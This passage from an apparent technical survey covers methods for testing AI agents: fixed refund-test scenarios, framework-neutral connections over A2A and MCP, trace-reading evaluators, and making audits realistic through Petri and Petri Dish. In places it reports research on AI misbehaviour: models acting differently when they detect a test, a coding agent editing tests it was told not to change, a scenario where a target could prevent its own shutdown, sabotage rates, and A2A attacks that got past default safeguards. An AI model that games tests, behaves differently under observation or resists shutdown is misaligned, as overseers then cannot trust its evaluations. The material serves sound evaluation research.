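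Freezing the discoveries takes some care, because they are a biased sample. Suppose the refund agent fails at random 5% of the time in every scenario. An auditor that tries 200 scenarios once each will record about ten failures, but if the shop reruns those ten scenarios once each, it has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures. The shop should rerun each scenario several times before treating it as a special weakness. It should also explore every candidate for the same length of time. If it searches only agent A for faults and then tests A and B on what it found, A will tend to look worse because the test consists of A's mistakes.

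A scenario helps rank agents only if some do better on it than others, so the most alarming scenarios are not always the best for ranking. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that some nearly always produced the behaviour, some almost never did, and those in between varied most from run to run. The variable scenarios can distinguish agents, but they need more repeats. A severe failure that all the candidates share still belongs in the shop's tests, as a condition for release rather than as part of the ranking.

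Keeping the topic fixed isn't enough to make an evaluation repeatable. Bloom writes new scenarios each time, even from the same configuration file, and its results depend on which model acts as the auditor. When the planted behaviour was increasingly excessive enthusiasm, GPT-5 as the auditor produced a gap of about 1 point between the altered and the normal model, while the other auditors produced about 6. Gupta and colleagues also ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves, varying how much reasoning the evaluating model did. The results agreed only weakly, with a coefficient of 0.38 where 1 means identical rankings, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly every configuration.

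Bloom can reuse exactly the same wording in single-message tests. In longer conversations, a script soon stops fitting the target's replies, so the shop would keep everything except the wording fixed: the scenarios, the customer's identity and facts, the auditor's model, its instructions and any background material, and whether it may roll back. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* lets users edit the output of each stage, so a team can correct the generated scenarios by hand before saving them as a numbered version.

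A fixed test can't find a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. The shop should therefore let a strong auditor explore every new release of its agent, and use the fixed test for the score. It should add the auditor's confirmed findings to the next version of the fixed test and rerun the previous agent on that version too.

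## Testing a system without using its software framework

Once the shop has a fixed refund test, it will want to use it on more than one agent. Its own agent might be a LangChain program, while a supplier offers a rival built on software it won't share. Many published benchmarks cannot compare the two, because they come with their own agent.

### Benchmarks with a built-in agent

When a benchmark has its own control loop, testing a different model may only require changing the model's name in the settings. According to the documentation for AgentBeats, an evaluation project linked to Berkeley RDI, testing is harder for an agent that has a different control flow, a predefined workflow or several cooperating models. The agent's developers have to adapt it to the benchmark's loop, and do so again for each new benchmark.

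Developers who adapt their agent to fit a benchmark may end up testing a different agent from the one customers use. Suppose an online shop's agent includes ordinary code that hides the refund tool from the model until the customer's email address matches the order. A benchmark that gives the model every tool from the start can't include that code, so the developers leave it out. The test may then record skipped identity checks that could never happen in the real shop.

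In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues argued that agent benchmarks mixed up the needs of model developers, who want to know what a model can do, with those of application developers, who have to choose a complete agent.

### What neutrality requires

Framework neutrality can be stated with the earlier notation, in which f(T, I) is the average score that target T gets from instrument I. Suppose agents T₁ and T₂ send the same messages, make the same tool calls and change the environment in the same ways, with the same probabilities. A neutral instrument satisfies

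f(T₁, I) = f(T₂, I)

whatever software produced the behaviour, and the evaluator does not have to rewrite I to test the second agent.

A neutral tester makes no assumptions about how the target works inside, but it still depends on an interface, which is an agreed way for the two to exchange messages. Neutrality also doesn't guarantee impartiality, because a judge that favours its own model family will do so over any interface.

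### Five ways to connect

The table runs from the most tightly coupled connection to the least.

| Connection | What the target's developer builds | What the evaluator may assume | What breaks when the framework changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the framework's code | Nothing, if the tester supports the framework | Access to internal objects, such as the agent's memory | Possibly the whole tester |
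| Launch adapter for each framework | Usually nothing, because the evaluator writes the adapter | It can start the agent, give it a task and collect the result | The adapter for that framework |
| Small web interface | A few web addresses that accept and return data in an agreed form | A valid request gets a reply in that form | Nothing in the tester, if the addresses still work |
| Shared agent protocol | A server that speaks the protocol | The protocol's messages and task states | Nothing in the tester, though the developer may have to update the server |
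| The interface that customers use | Nothing | Only what a customer can see and type | Nothing, though a redesigned chat page can break the tester |

A tester that calls the framework's code can pause the agent or read its memory. But the tester and the agent must then use the same version of the framework, and the tester can't test agents built with anything else.

A launch adapter is a small program that knows how to run one framework's agents. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) uses adapters to compare seven general-purpose scaffolds on 350 real software problems. Each adapter supplies five functions, which create the agent, send it the task, save its session, delete it and list the settings its container needs. The rest of the test software is the same for every scaffold. It takes the answer from the project's files, so the agent's last message can be structured data, prose or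 missing entirely. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a security test with 496 basic tasks, similarly puts one interface in front of three frameworks (Hermes, NanoClaw and OpenClaw). *AgentCompass* runs external frameworks as separate processes inside a sandbox, which also protects the tester from them. Each new framework still needs its own adapter, and the evaluator needs a copy of the agent, which the supplier may refuse to hand over.

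A supplier can keep its own software if the tester reaches the agent through a web interface. *A Protocol-Driven Platform for Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of LLM Agents* proposes an interface with two addresses, the Remote Agent Integration Protocol (RAIP). A request to /info returns a description of the data the agent accepts and produces, and a request to /invoke runs a task. The tester's TaskConfig layer inserts each test item into a template and extracts the answer from the reply with JMESPath, a query language for structured data. In a trial with 30 examples, the platform tested a teaching-assistant agent on course search, course details and recommendations. It also compared an agent that calls functions with one that follows a fixed graph of steps, without any change to the data or scoring. The trial is small, but it shows that one agent can be swapped for another on short tasks. For a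 refund conversation, the interface must also link each message to the earlier ones and signal that the agent is waiting for the customer. If every team adds its own version of these features, the interfaces will no longer be compatible.

A shared agent protocol settles such details in advance. Google introduced the best-known one, A2A, in April 2025. *A2ABreak* (2026) describes A2A's central principle as "opaque execution", meaning that agents work together using declared abilities and exchanged data, without revealing their reasoning, memory or tools.

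Finally, a tester can type into the same chat window as a customer. This requires no cooperation from the supplier and includes everything customers experience, but the tester can't see the tool calls. The tester also can't reset the agent or swap its database, so a successful trick could produce a real refund.

### The integration arithmetic

*CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) calls the work of connecting agents to benchmarks an "integration tax". It counts over 300 agent benchmarks, whose requirements differ widely. For example, WebArena needs a small private network of web services, and OSWorld needs a complete desktop operating system. GAIA supplies no tools, so each user has to build them.

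Connecting N agents to M benchmarks can take up to N × M custom links. With one shared interface, each agent and each benchmark needs a single link, for a total of N + M. Ten agents and ten benchmarks therefore need up to 100 custom links, or 20 links with a shared interface. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026) explains that, for the developer of one agent, the work no longer grows with the number of benchmarks.

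The saving depends on scale. One agent and one benchmark need one custom link but two shared ones, and two of each need four links either way. If a shared link takes c times as much work as a custom one, the shared interface saves work only when

c < (N × M)/(N + M)

For ten agents and ten benchmarks, the limit is five. A team with one agent and one test saves nothing, though it may still want the interface so it can test a supplier's agent later.

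Competing standards can also undo the reduction in integration work. Lacoste and colleagues note that several testing platforms, including NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, Harbor and OpenEnv, have each introduced their own interface. If ten agents and ten benchmarks all had to support five interfaces, they would need 100 links, as many as connecting each agent separately to each benchmark. *CUBE* is itself a proposed standard, based partly on MCP. It packages a benchmark so that any compatible platform can run it, whereas AgentBeats turns the evaluator into an agent. Lacoste and colleagues consider the two compatible, since an AgentBeats evaluator could run a benchmark packaged with *CUBE*. The two papers share seven authors, so they are not independent endorsements of the idea.

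An alternative is to use fewer benchmarks. Lacoste and colleagues argue that developers would overfit their agents to a small set, and that such sets become outdated. This is persuasive for general-purpose agents, but a shop that only needs to test refund handling has little use for 300 benchmarks.

### A refund test over A2A and MCP

A2A carries the conversation between tester and target, and MCP connects an agent to its tools. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes the messages and task states that A2A provides. A refund test could use the two protocols as follows:

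1. The shop starts a fresh copy of its agent and connects it to an MCP server run by the tester. Behind the server is a disposable copy of the shop's database. The agent requests a list of tools and receives an account lookup, an order lookup and a refund function.
2. The tester reads the target's agent card, a description of the agent's abilities that the agent's server or a public registry supplies.
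3. The auditor, playing the customer, asks for a refund on the $54 water bottle and gives the order number. The agent may answer immediately with a message or create a task, which has an identification number and a state.
4. The agent needs the customer's email address, so it asks for it and changes the task's state to "input-required". The auditor supplies the address, and the agent resumes work.
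5. The agent looks up the account and then issues the refund. Both calls go through the tester's MCP server, which records them in order. The tester can therefore check that identity came before refund without seeing the agent's code or prompts.
6. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The tester then inspects the refund table and grades the run as in any other test.

The tester has to keep its own controls out of the agent's list of tools. *CUBE* reserves some functions for the agent, such as listing and calling tools, and others for the test harness, such as resetting the task. An agent that could call the grading function might keep adjusting its answer until the score was high enough.

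These steps also require that the agent can accept tools from an outside server. If the refund function is fixed in the agent's code, the shop can leave it there, point it at the disposable database and log the calls at the database.

RDI Foundation's *Tau2 Green Agent* tests customer-service agents by running the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench over the A2A protocol. It returns the pass rate, the reward for each task and the time taken. By default, GPT-4o mini plays the customer at temperature 0, and a task may take up to 200 steps. Whoever requests the test can change these settings, so two scores may not be comparable.

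### AgentBeats

The tester for τ²-bench runs on the AgentBeats platform. *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu et al., 2026) proposes that every benchmark should become an agent, an approach it calls agentified agent assessment. A "judge agent" holds the tasks, manages the run and scores the result, so it combines the roles of auditor, judge and test harness. It communicates with the agent being tested, the "subject agent", over A2A, and both use MCP for tools. A single interface serves both the benchmark and the agent, whereas conventional benchmarking needs a separate one for each.

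AgentBeats lets developers use any programming language or framework, as long as the agent runs as an A2A server. Its tutorial describes four kinds of test. The judge agent can grade a finished product such as a report or code, watch what the subject does in an environment the judge provides, hold a conversation with the subject, or run a game between several subjects. The refund test combines a conversation with an environment that the judge watches.

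Openness is harder to standardise than messages. A company may not want to publish its agent, and a benchmark's author may need to hide the answers. Liu and colleagues define five operation modes to accommodate such limits on openness, privacy and reproducibility. According to Lacoste and colleagues, the modes range from local development to hosted deployment. In the tutorial, a developer first tries both agents on a local computer. For a public result, the developer supplies each agent as a container, and AgentBeats runs them in a clean environment on GitHub's servers. One file lists the two agents and all the settings so that others can repeat the run. The result joins the leaderboard only after the benchmark's author approves it.

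AgentBeats requires each agent to start every assessment without memories or files from earlier ones. Starting the agent in a new container ensures this for anything stored inside the container. If the agent being tested is a remote service, the assessment relies on the supplier to reset it.

The tutorial's sample leaderboard also has a statistical flaw, because its query keeps only each agent's best run. If an agent's score varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten submissions will be about 4.6 points above its true average. Benchmark authors can remove this advantage by writing a query that averages all approved runs.

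Liu and colleagues tested the approach in a five-month open competition, which attracted 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 subject agents from independent participants. Participants first built benchmarks, then built agents to do well on them. The last round rewarded consistent performance across many judge agents, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). This turnout is good evidence that developers outside the project can build for the interface and that it suits many kinds of benchmark, but not that the scores are accurate. It is weaker evidence that companies would do the same work unpaid, because the organisers offered over $1 million in prizes, cloud credits and other resources.

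The evidence on accuracy comes from a case study of coding agents, in which Liu and colleagues found that AgentBeats preserved the publicly recorded results. They also obtained direct comparisons between agents that nobody had published before. If an agent scores the same through A2A as it did in the original test, the interface probably hasn't changed its behaviour much. But a coding agent usually delivers a set of file changes, which are easy to send as one package. The refund agent has to exchange many messages and use tools along the way, so more can go wrong, and the shop would need its own check.

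### An evaluator for scientific code

*An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a second working design, which won third place in the competition's coding track. PETSc is a large library of numerical methods for scientific programs. The evaluator sends a problem over A2A, and the target returns program files with instructions for running them. The target can be on another machine or behind a firewall.

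Here the evaluator, not the target, uses MCP. It calls one tool to compile the program and another to run it, both in a sandbox. The program then passes through 14 checks in three stages. Four gates come first, and the program scores zero if it fails to compile, crashes, misuses memory or breaks basic rules of the library. Two measurements follow, for speed and numerical accuracy. If ε is the relative error and τ the tolerance, the accuracy score is

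s = min(1, e^(−ε/τ))

With the default tolerance of 0.001, an error of 0.1% scores about 0.37. The last eight checks cover qualities such as readability and the choice of method, and six of them use a model as judge. Running the expensive checks last saves money, because many programs never reach them. Of 54 attempts by three models on six problems, 25 failed a gate.

Testing only the output would have missed some faults. Many programs ran correctly but handled errors in a style that PETSc had abandoned in 2022. Of the 29 programs that passed the gates, 20 scored exactly 0.30 for error handling.

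Because the target hands over a finished program, the evaluator can store it and grade it again. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 grade identical programs from one run, and the overall scores for each target differed by at most 0.6 points. Scores varied much more when the targets wrote new programs. GPT-5.2's programs came first in that run, with 56.4 points out of 100, but its average over three runs was 32.6, the lowest of the three models.

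Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt, without compiler feedback. The experiment therefore compared three models in nearly the same simple setup and provides little evidence about agents with different internal designs.

Ni and colleagues provide small-scale evidence that an evaluator can test agents without information about their methods. Their A2A evaluator gave 203 logic problems to two agents, both based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One reasoned step by step in words and answered 73.9% correctly. The other translated each problem into a program, ran a logic solver and repaired its own code up to three times, and it answered 86.7% correctly. The evaluator also recorded timeouts, crashes and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, which matters more when a network connects the evaluator and the agent.

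### Wrappers that change the result

An agent that doesn't support the protocol needs an adapter, a program that translates between the protocol and the agent's usual inputs and outputs. The adapter becomes part of what the evaluator tests, and a poor one can greatly lower the score. Zheng and colleagues found that the scaffold OpenClaw, running the model GLM 5.1, solved 19.3% of the problems with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with their full one.

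Most of that difference came from submitted changes that could not be applied to the project, not from the agent's ability to write code. This happened to 69.1% of changes with the minimal adapter and under 1.5% with the full adapter. Among changes that could be applied, about 62% succeeded with the minimal adapter and 72% with the full one. A reader who saw only the 19.3% would have concluded that the agent was bad at programming.

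Small settings can cause similar problems. Zhang and colleagues found that the default 4,096-token limit on a model's reply cut off the longest programs and made them invalid, so they raised it to 32,000. In a refund test, a wrapper might drop the order history from each message or time out after 30 seconds when the shop's own website would allow two minutes.

Evaluators can check the connection with a scripted agent. Every *CUBE* package must include one that is guaranteed to solve a sample task, so anyone can confirm, without using a language model, that a correct answer gets full marks. If the shop's scripted refund agent scores less than 100%, the fault is in the test or the connection.

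A script can't show whether the wrapper changes how a real agent behaves. To find out, the evaluator can run the same agent with and without the wrapper and compare the scores. Harbor validates its benchmark adapters with parity experiments of this kind. These experiments need many runs. At a pass rate of about 90%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 conversations in each condition and just under 3 with 1,000.

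The shop should also ask who writes the wrapper. The supplier knows its agent best but could add help that customers never get, such as an extra instruction to check identity. If the evaluator writes the wrapper, the supplier can blame a bad score on it. Publishing the wrapper's code and letting both sides run the comparison would settle most of these disputes.

### Moving versions and insecure protocols

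Saying that an agent supports A2A doesn't fully describe its interface. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), version 1.0 of A2A defines three formats for the same messages: JSON-RPC, HTTP with JSON, and gRPC. A tester that supports only one of them cannot communicate with an agent that supports only another. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) reports that version 1.0.1, released in May 2026, introduced extensions, which can add new data, requirements, methods and task states. A tester that doesn't recognise a new state may time out and record a failure.

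A shared protocol still requires maintenance, because although a change of framework no longer affects the tester, a change of protocol can affect every agent at once. Evaluators should record the protocol version, message format and extensions as part of the test setup, along with the version of the target's scaffold. *Herculean* (2026), a financial benchmark that compares five agent frameworks, publishes exact version numbers for four of them, such as OpenClaw 2026.9.9. When the protocol changes, the shop should retest last month's agent, as it would after any other change to the test.

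The protocol also has security weaknesses. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into tampering with the components that agents rely on and flaws in the protocol's logic. It reports six attacks on official A2A demonstrations in travel, healthcare and finance, which consistently got past the default safeguards. Evaluators therefore shouldn't rely on those defaults, but the result doesn't indicate how often attacks on real services would succeed, because demonstrations usually have less protection than products.

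A tester deliberately connects to agents that may misbehave, so it should treat the agent card and every message as untrusted text, run the target on an isolated network and give the target no working passwords. The judge needs the same protection, since a target's message could contain instructions meant for the judge.

### Model or system?

A neutral interface lets an evaluator test a complete agent without access to its internals, but there is disagreement about whether a complete agent is the right thing to test.

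The argument for testing the model is that it shows whether the model caused a difference in results. If one agent has a better model and another has better tools, comparing them can't show which difference mattered. *UniACE* (2026) therefore runs different benchmarks with one fixed scaffold, so that users can change only the model. A company deciding which model to buy needs this kind of comparison, as does a laboratory that wants to know whether training improved its model.

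In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) argue for testing an agent's whole configuration. They gave an agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating galaxies' redshift (a measure related to their distance) from images, and varied five things: the information it received, how it reasoned, whether the prompt told it to check its work, its time limit and the size of its model. They tested all 432 combinations five times on each task. Information had a larger effect than any other factor, including model size. But the information ranged from no help to a complete recipe for the task, while the models were three sizes from one family. A wider range of models might have changed the order.

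Wiedmann and colleagues' results on interactions are harder to dismiss. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Asking the agent to verify its answer barely changed its checking behaviour, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. A test of the model alone would miss such effects. They also found that in 42% of configurations, some of the five runs finished and others did not, so a single run is a poor guide to either a model or a system.

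Zheng and colleagues found the same kind of interaction in experiments with ordinary coding agents. The table gives the share of problems that two models solved in five of the study's scaffolds.

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 10.3 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 10.3 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 11.4 |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 16.2 |
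| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 24.4 |

GLM 5.1 is better than Qwen in every scaffold, so testing both in any one scaffold would have ranked them correctly. But its advantage is more than twice as large in GenericAgent as in Hermes, and Qwen in the best scaffold matches GLM in the worst. A buyer who looked only at a ranking of models would miss this, as well as the difference in cost. With GLM 5.1, GenericAgent cost $86 for all 350 problems and nanobot cost $525.

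The AgentBeats documentation claims that its tests directly reflect performance in production, which is too strong. Agents start each test with an empty memory, and a container may have different computing resources from the real service. The claim holds only to the extent that the submitted agent, its tools and its settings match those used in production.

The shop should choose its test to suit the decision it has to make. When it chooses between its own agent and the supplier's, it should test both as complete systems, because that is what customers will deal with. When it considers a cheaper model for its own agent, it should keep the scaffold fixed and change only the model. If the supplier won't disclose which model its agent uses, the shop can still test the agent over A2A, but it can't attribute the score to a particular model. It also needs the supplier to promise to announce any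 change, so that it can rerun the test.

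## What the evaluator can see, and how real the test is

Testing an agent through a neutral interface lets the shop compare suppliers without access to their code, but it gives the tester less evidence, because an agent reached over a protocol need only expose its messages. The test may also be less realistic, because a tester outside the agent's normal surroundings has to imitate them, and the agent may detect the imitation.

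### Three evaluators on the same traces

In *Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks*, Zhang, Arvin and colleagues (2026), all at Amazon, measured what an evaluator gains from seeing more. They used two agents that answer analysts' questions about a retailer's supply chain, one handling demand forecasts and the other delivery times. Each agent has nine tools, such as a database query and a calculator. The researchers stored the trace, or record, of each run and gave the same traces to every evaluator, so any difference between verdicts came from the evaluators.

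They compared three tools:

- **Agenta** compares strings. It measures how closely the agent's text matches a reference text and searches for fixed patterns, without using a model.
- **PromptFoo** has a model read the agent's reply, plus any extra text that the user supplies.
- **Strands Evals** has a model read the whole trace, including every tool call and its result.

To measure decision consistency, the researchers graded 20 cases per agent five times and counted how often all five verdicts agreed. For the two tools that use a judge model, they repeated this with three different judge models. To measure accuracy, they used 72 cases, 33 of which contained at least one failure according to the company's own experts.

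| Evaluator | What it reads | Decision consistency | Failures caught | Good cases flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenta | Strings | 100% | 33 of 33 | 39 of 39 (100%) |
| PromptFoo | Reply and supplied text | 92% | 29 of 33 | 19 of 39 (48.7%) |
| Strands Evals | Full trace | 82% | 30 of 33 | 4 of 39 (10.3%) |

Agenta was the most repeatable evaluator, but it flagged all 72 cases, so its verdict gave no information about any of them. It was perfectly consistent because it used a string comparison, which gives the same answer every time.

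A common summary score partly hides this. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are correct, and it ignores good cases that the evaluator rightly passed. If a share p of all cases are failures, an evaluator that flags everything scores

F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

Because 33 of the 72 cases are failures, a tool that flagged every case would have an F1 score of 0.63, not far below PromptFoo's 0.72. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of failures caught separates the tools better. The difference is 81 percentage points for Strands Evals, 39 for PromptFoo and zero for Agenta.

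The trace reader's 82% is also an average over three judge models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose for the accuracy test, all five verdicts agreed in about 92% of cases, compared with about 70% for the small open-weight model Qwen3 32B. A team that reads full traces can therefore recover much of the lost consistency by choosing a better judge. Zhang and colleagues still advise against letting any of these models block or approve a release automatically, since one flipped verdict could decide the outcome.

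### Where the trace made the difference

| Kind of failure | Number | Caught by the text reader | Caught by the trace reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty database query | 28 | 89% | 89% |
| Wrong use of tools | 9 | 11% | 89% |
| Wrong answer | 6 | 0% | 83% |

The two evaluators caught equally many failures involving faulty queries because the researchers had given the text reader the query itself, so both had the same evidence. This is the best sign in the study that differences in their results came from the evidence each had, rather than from some other advantage of the trace-reading tool.

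An evaluator that sees only an agent's reply can't tell whether the agent used a tool. In one test, the agent was supposed to explain a statistical term without querying the database. An agent that ran a needless query first could give the same explanation.

Missing evidence also causes false alarms. When judging whether an agent had invented its figures, the text reader wrongly flagged 52% of good cases, while the trace reader flagged none. The text reader had received descriptions of the tool results but not the data itself, so it couldn't confirm the figures. A judge that can answer "Unknown", as Anthropic recommends, might have reported the missing data instead of guessing.

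The trace reader also helped uncover a bug the developers hadn't known about. One agent sometimes wrote a query with an expression that its database didn't support. The database returned nothing instead of an error, and the agent told the user that no data existed. A refund agent with the same bug would tell genuine customers that it couldn't find their orders.

An evaluator can see some failures from the reply alone, without a trace. PromptFoo can also generate hostile prompts, and the researchers used these to find 15 new security failures, such as an agent revealing the names of internal database tables.

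### How far the Amazon result carries

Both agents came from one company, did similar work and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge in the accuracy test was a newer model from the same family, so it may have been lenient, though both model-based tools used the same judge.

Besides reading different material, the tools had different instructions and scoring rules. PromptFoo also ran its Claude judges at temperature 0, while Strands Evals used the provider's default, so temperature may explain part of the gap between 92% and 82% consistency. The trace also helped in Mohammadi's test on the simulated support desk, which kept the judge model the same but changed the judge's instructions along with the trace.

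The test was unfair to Agenta because the reference texts described good behaviour, for example that the agent should recognise a date as being in the future, and no correct reply would closely match such a description. The result shows that comparing strings is a bad way to grade open-ended answers, but it is weak evidence about code checks in general. Even in this study, hand-written patterns caught 93% of one agent's faulty queries, but none of the other agent's, where the errors were in the meaning of the query.

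The tool-use rates come from only nine failures, with the trace reader scoring 89% (eight of nine) and the text reader 11% (one of nine). With so small a sample, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 98% for the trace reader and from 2% to 44% for the text reader. These ranges don't overlap, so the trace reader's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The experts changed nine of the 72 labels from pass to fail after an evaluator had flagged the cases. These corrections may all be right, and they show that a model judge can find errors that people miss. But a review that starts from an evaluator's flags tends to favour that evaluator. Four of the six wrong answers in the table are relabelled cases, so the comparison of 83% with 0% deserves little weight. The relabelled cases involved faulty queries and misread calculations, so they do not affect the result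 for tool use.

When Zhang and colleagues excluded the nine cases from their overall result, the share of failures that the trace reader caught fell only from 91% to 88%. The same check gives the trace reader's false-alarm rate as 13% instead of 10.3%. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, but a single case could produce it.

### A standard format for traces

If a trace is in a standard format, an evaluator can read it without calling the target's framework. Strands Evals reads traces in the OpenTelemetry format. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what a program does, and it is used well beyond AI.

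An OpenTelemetry trace is a tree of "spans". Each span records one operation, with its name, its start and end times, a link to the operation that triggered it and labelled details. Shared naming rules for AI software cover details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens. For one refund, the tree might have a span for the whole conversation, with spans below it for each call to the model, the account lookup and the refund. An evaluator can use these spans to check that the lookup came before the refund, whichever framework the supplier used.

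The supplier has to switch on recording and hand over the trace, which can then provide the internal steps that A2A leaves out.

A common format doesn't make every tool easy to connect. Strands Evals, the tool that did best, was also the closest to the framework of Amazon's two agents. It belongs to the same software stack, and the researchers set it up in about half an hour. They rejected two other tools that can see inside a run, partly because these would have taken three or four hours to set up and needed workarounds or changes to the agents' code.

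### What a trace leaves out

A trace contains only what the developer chose to record. Many developers leave out the text of prompts and tool results because it may include personal data, or record only a sample of runs to save money. A trace without that text would show that the refund agent looked up an account, but not whether the email address came from the customer or from the order record. Code that the developer never connected to the recorder produces no spans.

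Two complete traces may still differ in how much detail they contain. One framework might record each tool call separately, while another records a whole step as one span. A judge that sees more of one agent's mistakes than another's will rank them unfairly. The shop can prevent this by listing the details it requires from every supplier and removing anything extra before the judge reads the traces.

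Traces also vary in how much they show of a model's reasoning, the text that some models write before they act. In the experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 always supplied readable reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied summaries, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes supplied neither. If a test counts how often a target's reasoning mentions a suspicion or plan, a target that shows less of its reasoning will look better.

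The target's own software writes the trace. A span labelled "identity confirmed" may come from a function that always returns "confirmed". A supplier could also edit the trace, although honest mistakes are probably more common. The evaluator should therefore compare the trace with records it controls, such as its own tool server's log and the disposable database. If the database shows a refund with no matching span, the trace is incomplete. No outside record can confirm steps that stay inside the agent, so the evaluator has to trust the trace for those.

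### How a simulation gives itself away

Even a complete and accurate trace shows only how the agent behaved in the test. If the agent recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently with customers.

In its work on Petri 2.0, Anthropic distinguishes two sources of cues that can reveal a test to the target. Some come from the task, such as a scenario that gives the target unusual authority or access to secrets, and removing them would often defeat the purpose of the test. Others come from the environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly, tool results that contradict each other or an obvious trap, and evaluators can usually avoid these. In a test of the refund agent, an impostor is part of the task, but a shop with three orders and a customer called Test User is a fault in the environment.

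An unrealistic test can make a target look safer or more dangerous than it is. The usual worry is that a target behaves better when it suspects a test, so its developers overestimate its safety. But a model that takes a scenario for a puzzle or a piece of fiction may also do things it would not do for a real user. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments, together with fewer nudges to misbehave, cut measured sabotage to almost nothing.

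The simplest way to detect test awareness is to look for it in the target's reasoning. Earlier researchers found stated suspicions of being tested in 17% to 21% of Petri audits of some models. The true rate of awareness is probably higher, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

The alternative is to ask a judge to tell tests from real use. The judge receives one transcript of an audit and one of a real conversation and picks the more realistic. The realism win rate is

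W = (pairs in which the judge picks the audit)/(all pairs)

If the judge can't tell the transcripts apart, W is about 50%. This measure probably overstates awareness, because a model that can spot a test when asked to compare transcripts may not notice one while working on a task.

W also depends on the judge and on the real conversations. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged audits of itself, it picked the ordinary Petri audit in 66% of pairs, more often than chance. Audits of Haiku were probably no more convincing than audits of other models, and Haiku may be worse at recognising them. W is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of a test under the same judge.

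### Real prompts, tools and code

An auditor that has to invent a company's instructions, tools and files will leave signs that they are made up. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor a library of real ones to copy or adapt. They ran 50 audits to see whether a coding agent would cheat by changing tests that the user had told it not to change. The agent had to fix a program, but no honest fix could pass one of the tests.

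With the library, the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% of paired comparisons between an audit and a real coding session, so the judge still identified the audit about two times in three. The judge cited a "too clean" setting much less often but inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to track than an invented one.

The more realistic audits did not clearly change the target's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before, and an older Claude model cheated slightly more often, but with wide margins of error. Realism may matter little for this behaviour, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise.

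The library also had little effect where the task itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library brought it only to 19.3%. Examples of real user messages did not noticeably improve tests of ordinary chat either.

A win rate of 50% may be impossible for such scenarios. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with each other, the judge tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. A real customer who tries to trick the refund agent might look just as artificial to the judge.

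Making a test subtler can cause the target to miss the opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, these changes cut stated awareness of being tested in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several targets also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but this was not necessarily better behaviour. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some targets had missed the hidden temptation altogether. An evaluator should check that the target saw the opportunity before counting its restraint as a pass.

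### Petri Dish

Instead of imitating the agent's surroundings, a tester can use the real ones. Petri Dish, which Meridian Labs developed with UK AISI's red team, runs the target inside its production scaffold. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes how this works:

1. The coding agent starts in an isolated container with its real instructions and its real list of tools. The auditor writes neither.
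2. The auditor sends messages as a user would.
3. When the target calls a tool, the auditor intercepts the call and makes up the result. Only harmless internal tools, such as the agent's own to-do list, run normally.
4. Scaffolds often insert notes into the conversation, such as the current folder or a reminder. Dish recognises these notes, and the auditor can rewrite them before the target sees them, for example so that they match the invented scenario.
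5. The judge grades the transcript as in any Petri audit.

According to Meridian Labs' *Dish*, a scenario can also specify a container with a real project inside, so the agent finds real files.

Dish gives up some framework neutrality in exchange. It recognises the inserted notes by their format, which differs between scaffolds. It supports three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), and anyone who wants to test another has to add support for it. The shop could do that for its own refund agent, but not for a supplier's agent that it can reach only through a web address, because Dish has to run the scaffold itself. Meridian Labs recommends ordinary Petri for broad comparisons of models and Dish for realistic assessments of deployed coding agents.

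### Critique refinement

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish together with what they call critique refinement, a method for improving the auditor's own messages and tool results. The auditor drafts its next action, a separate copy of the target model explains what makes the draft look like a test, and the auditor rewrites it. Another copy of the target model then compares the two versions, and the audit continues with the one that looks more like real use. In the main version, the auditor develops four drafts in parallel, each through two rounds of criticism, and a knockout tournament decides which of the winners to use.

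The table gives realism win rates before and after each change. Dish ran on 24 coding scenarios and critique refinement on 149 scenarios of all kinds, so the columns are not directly comparable.

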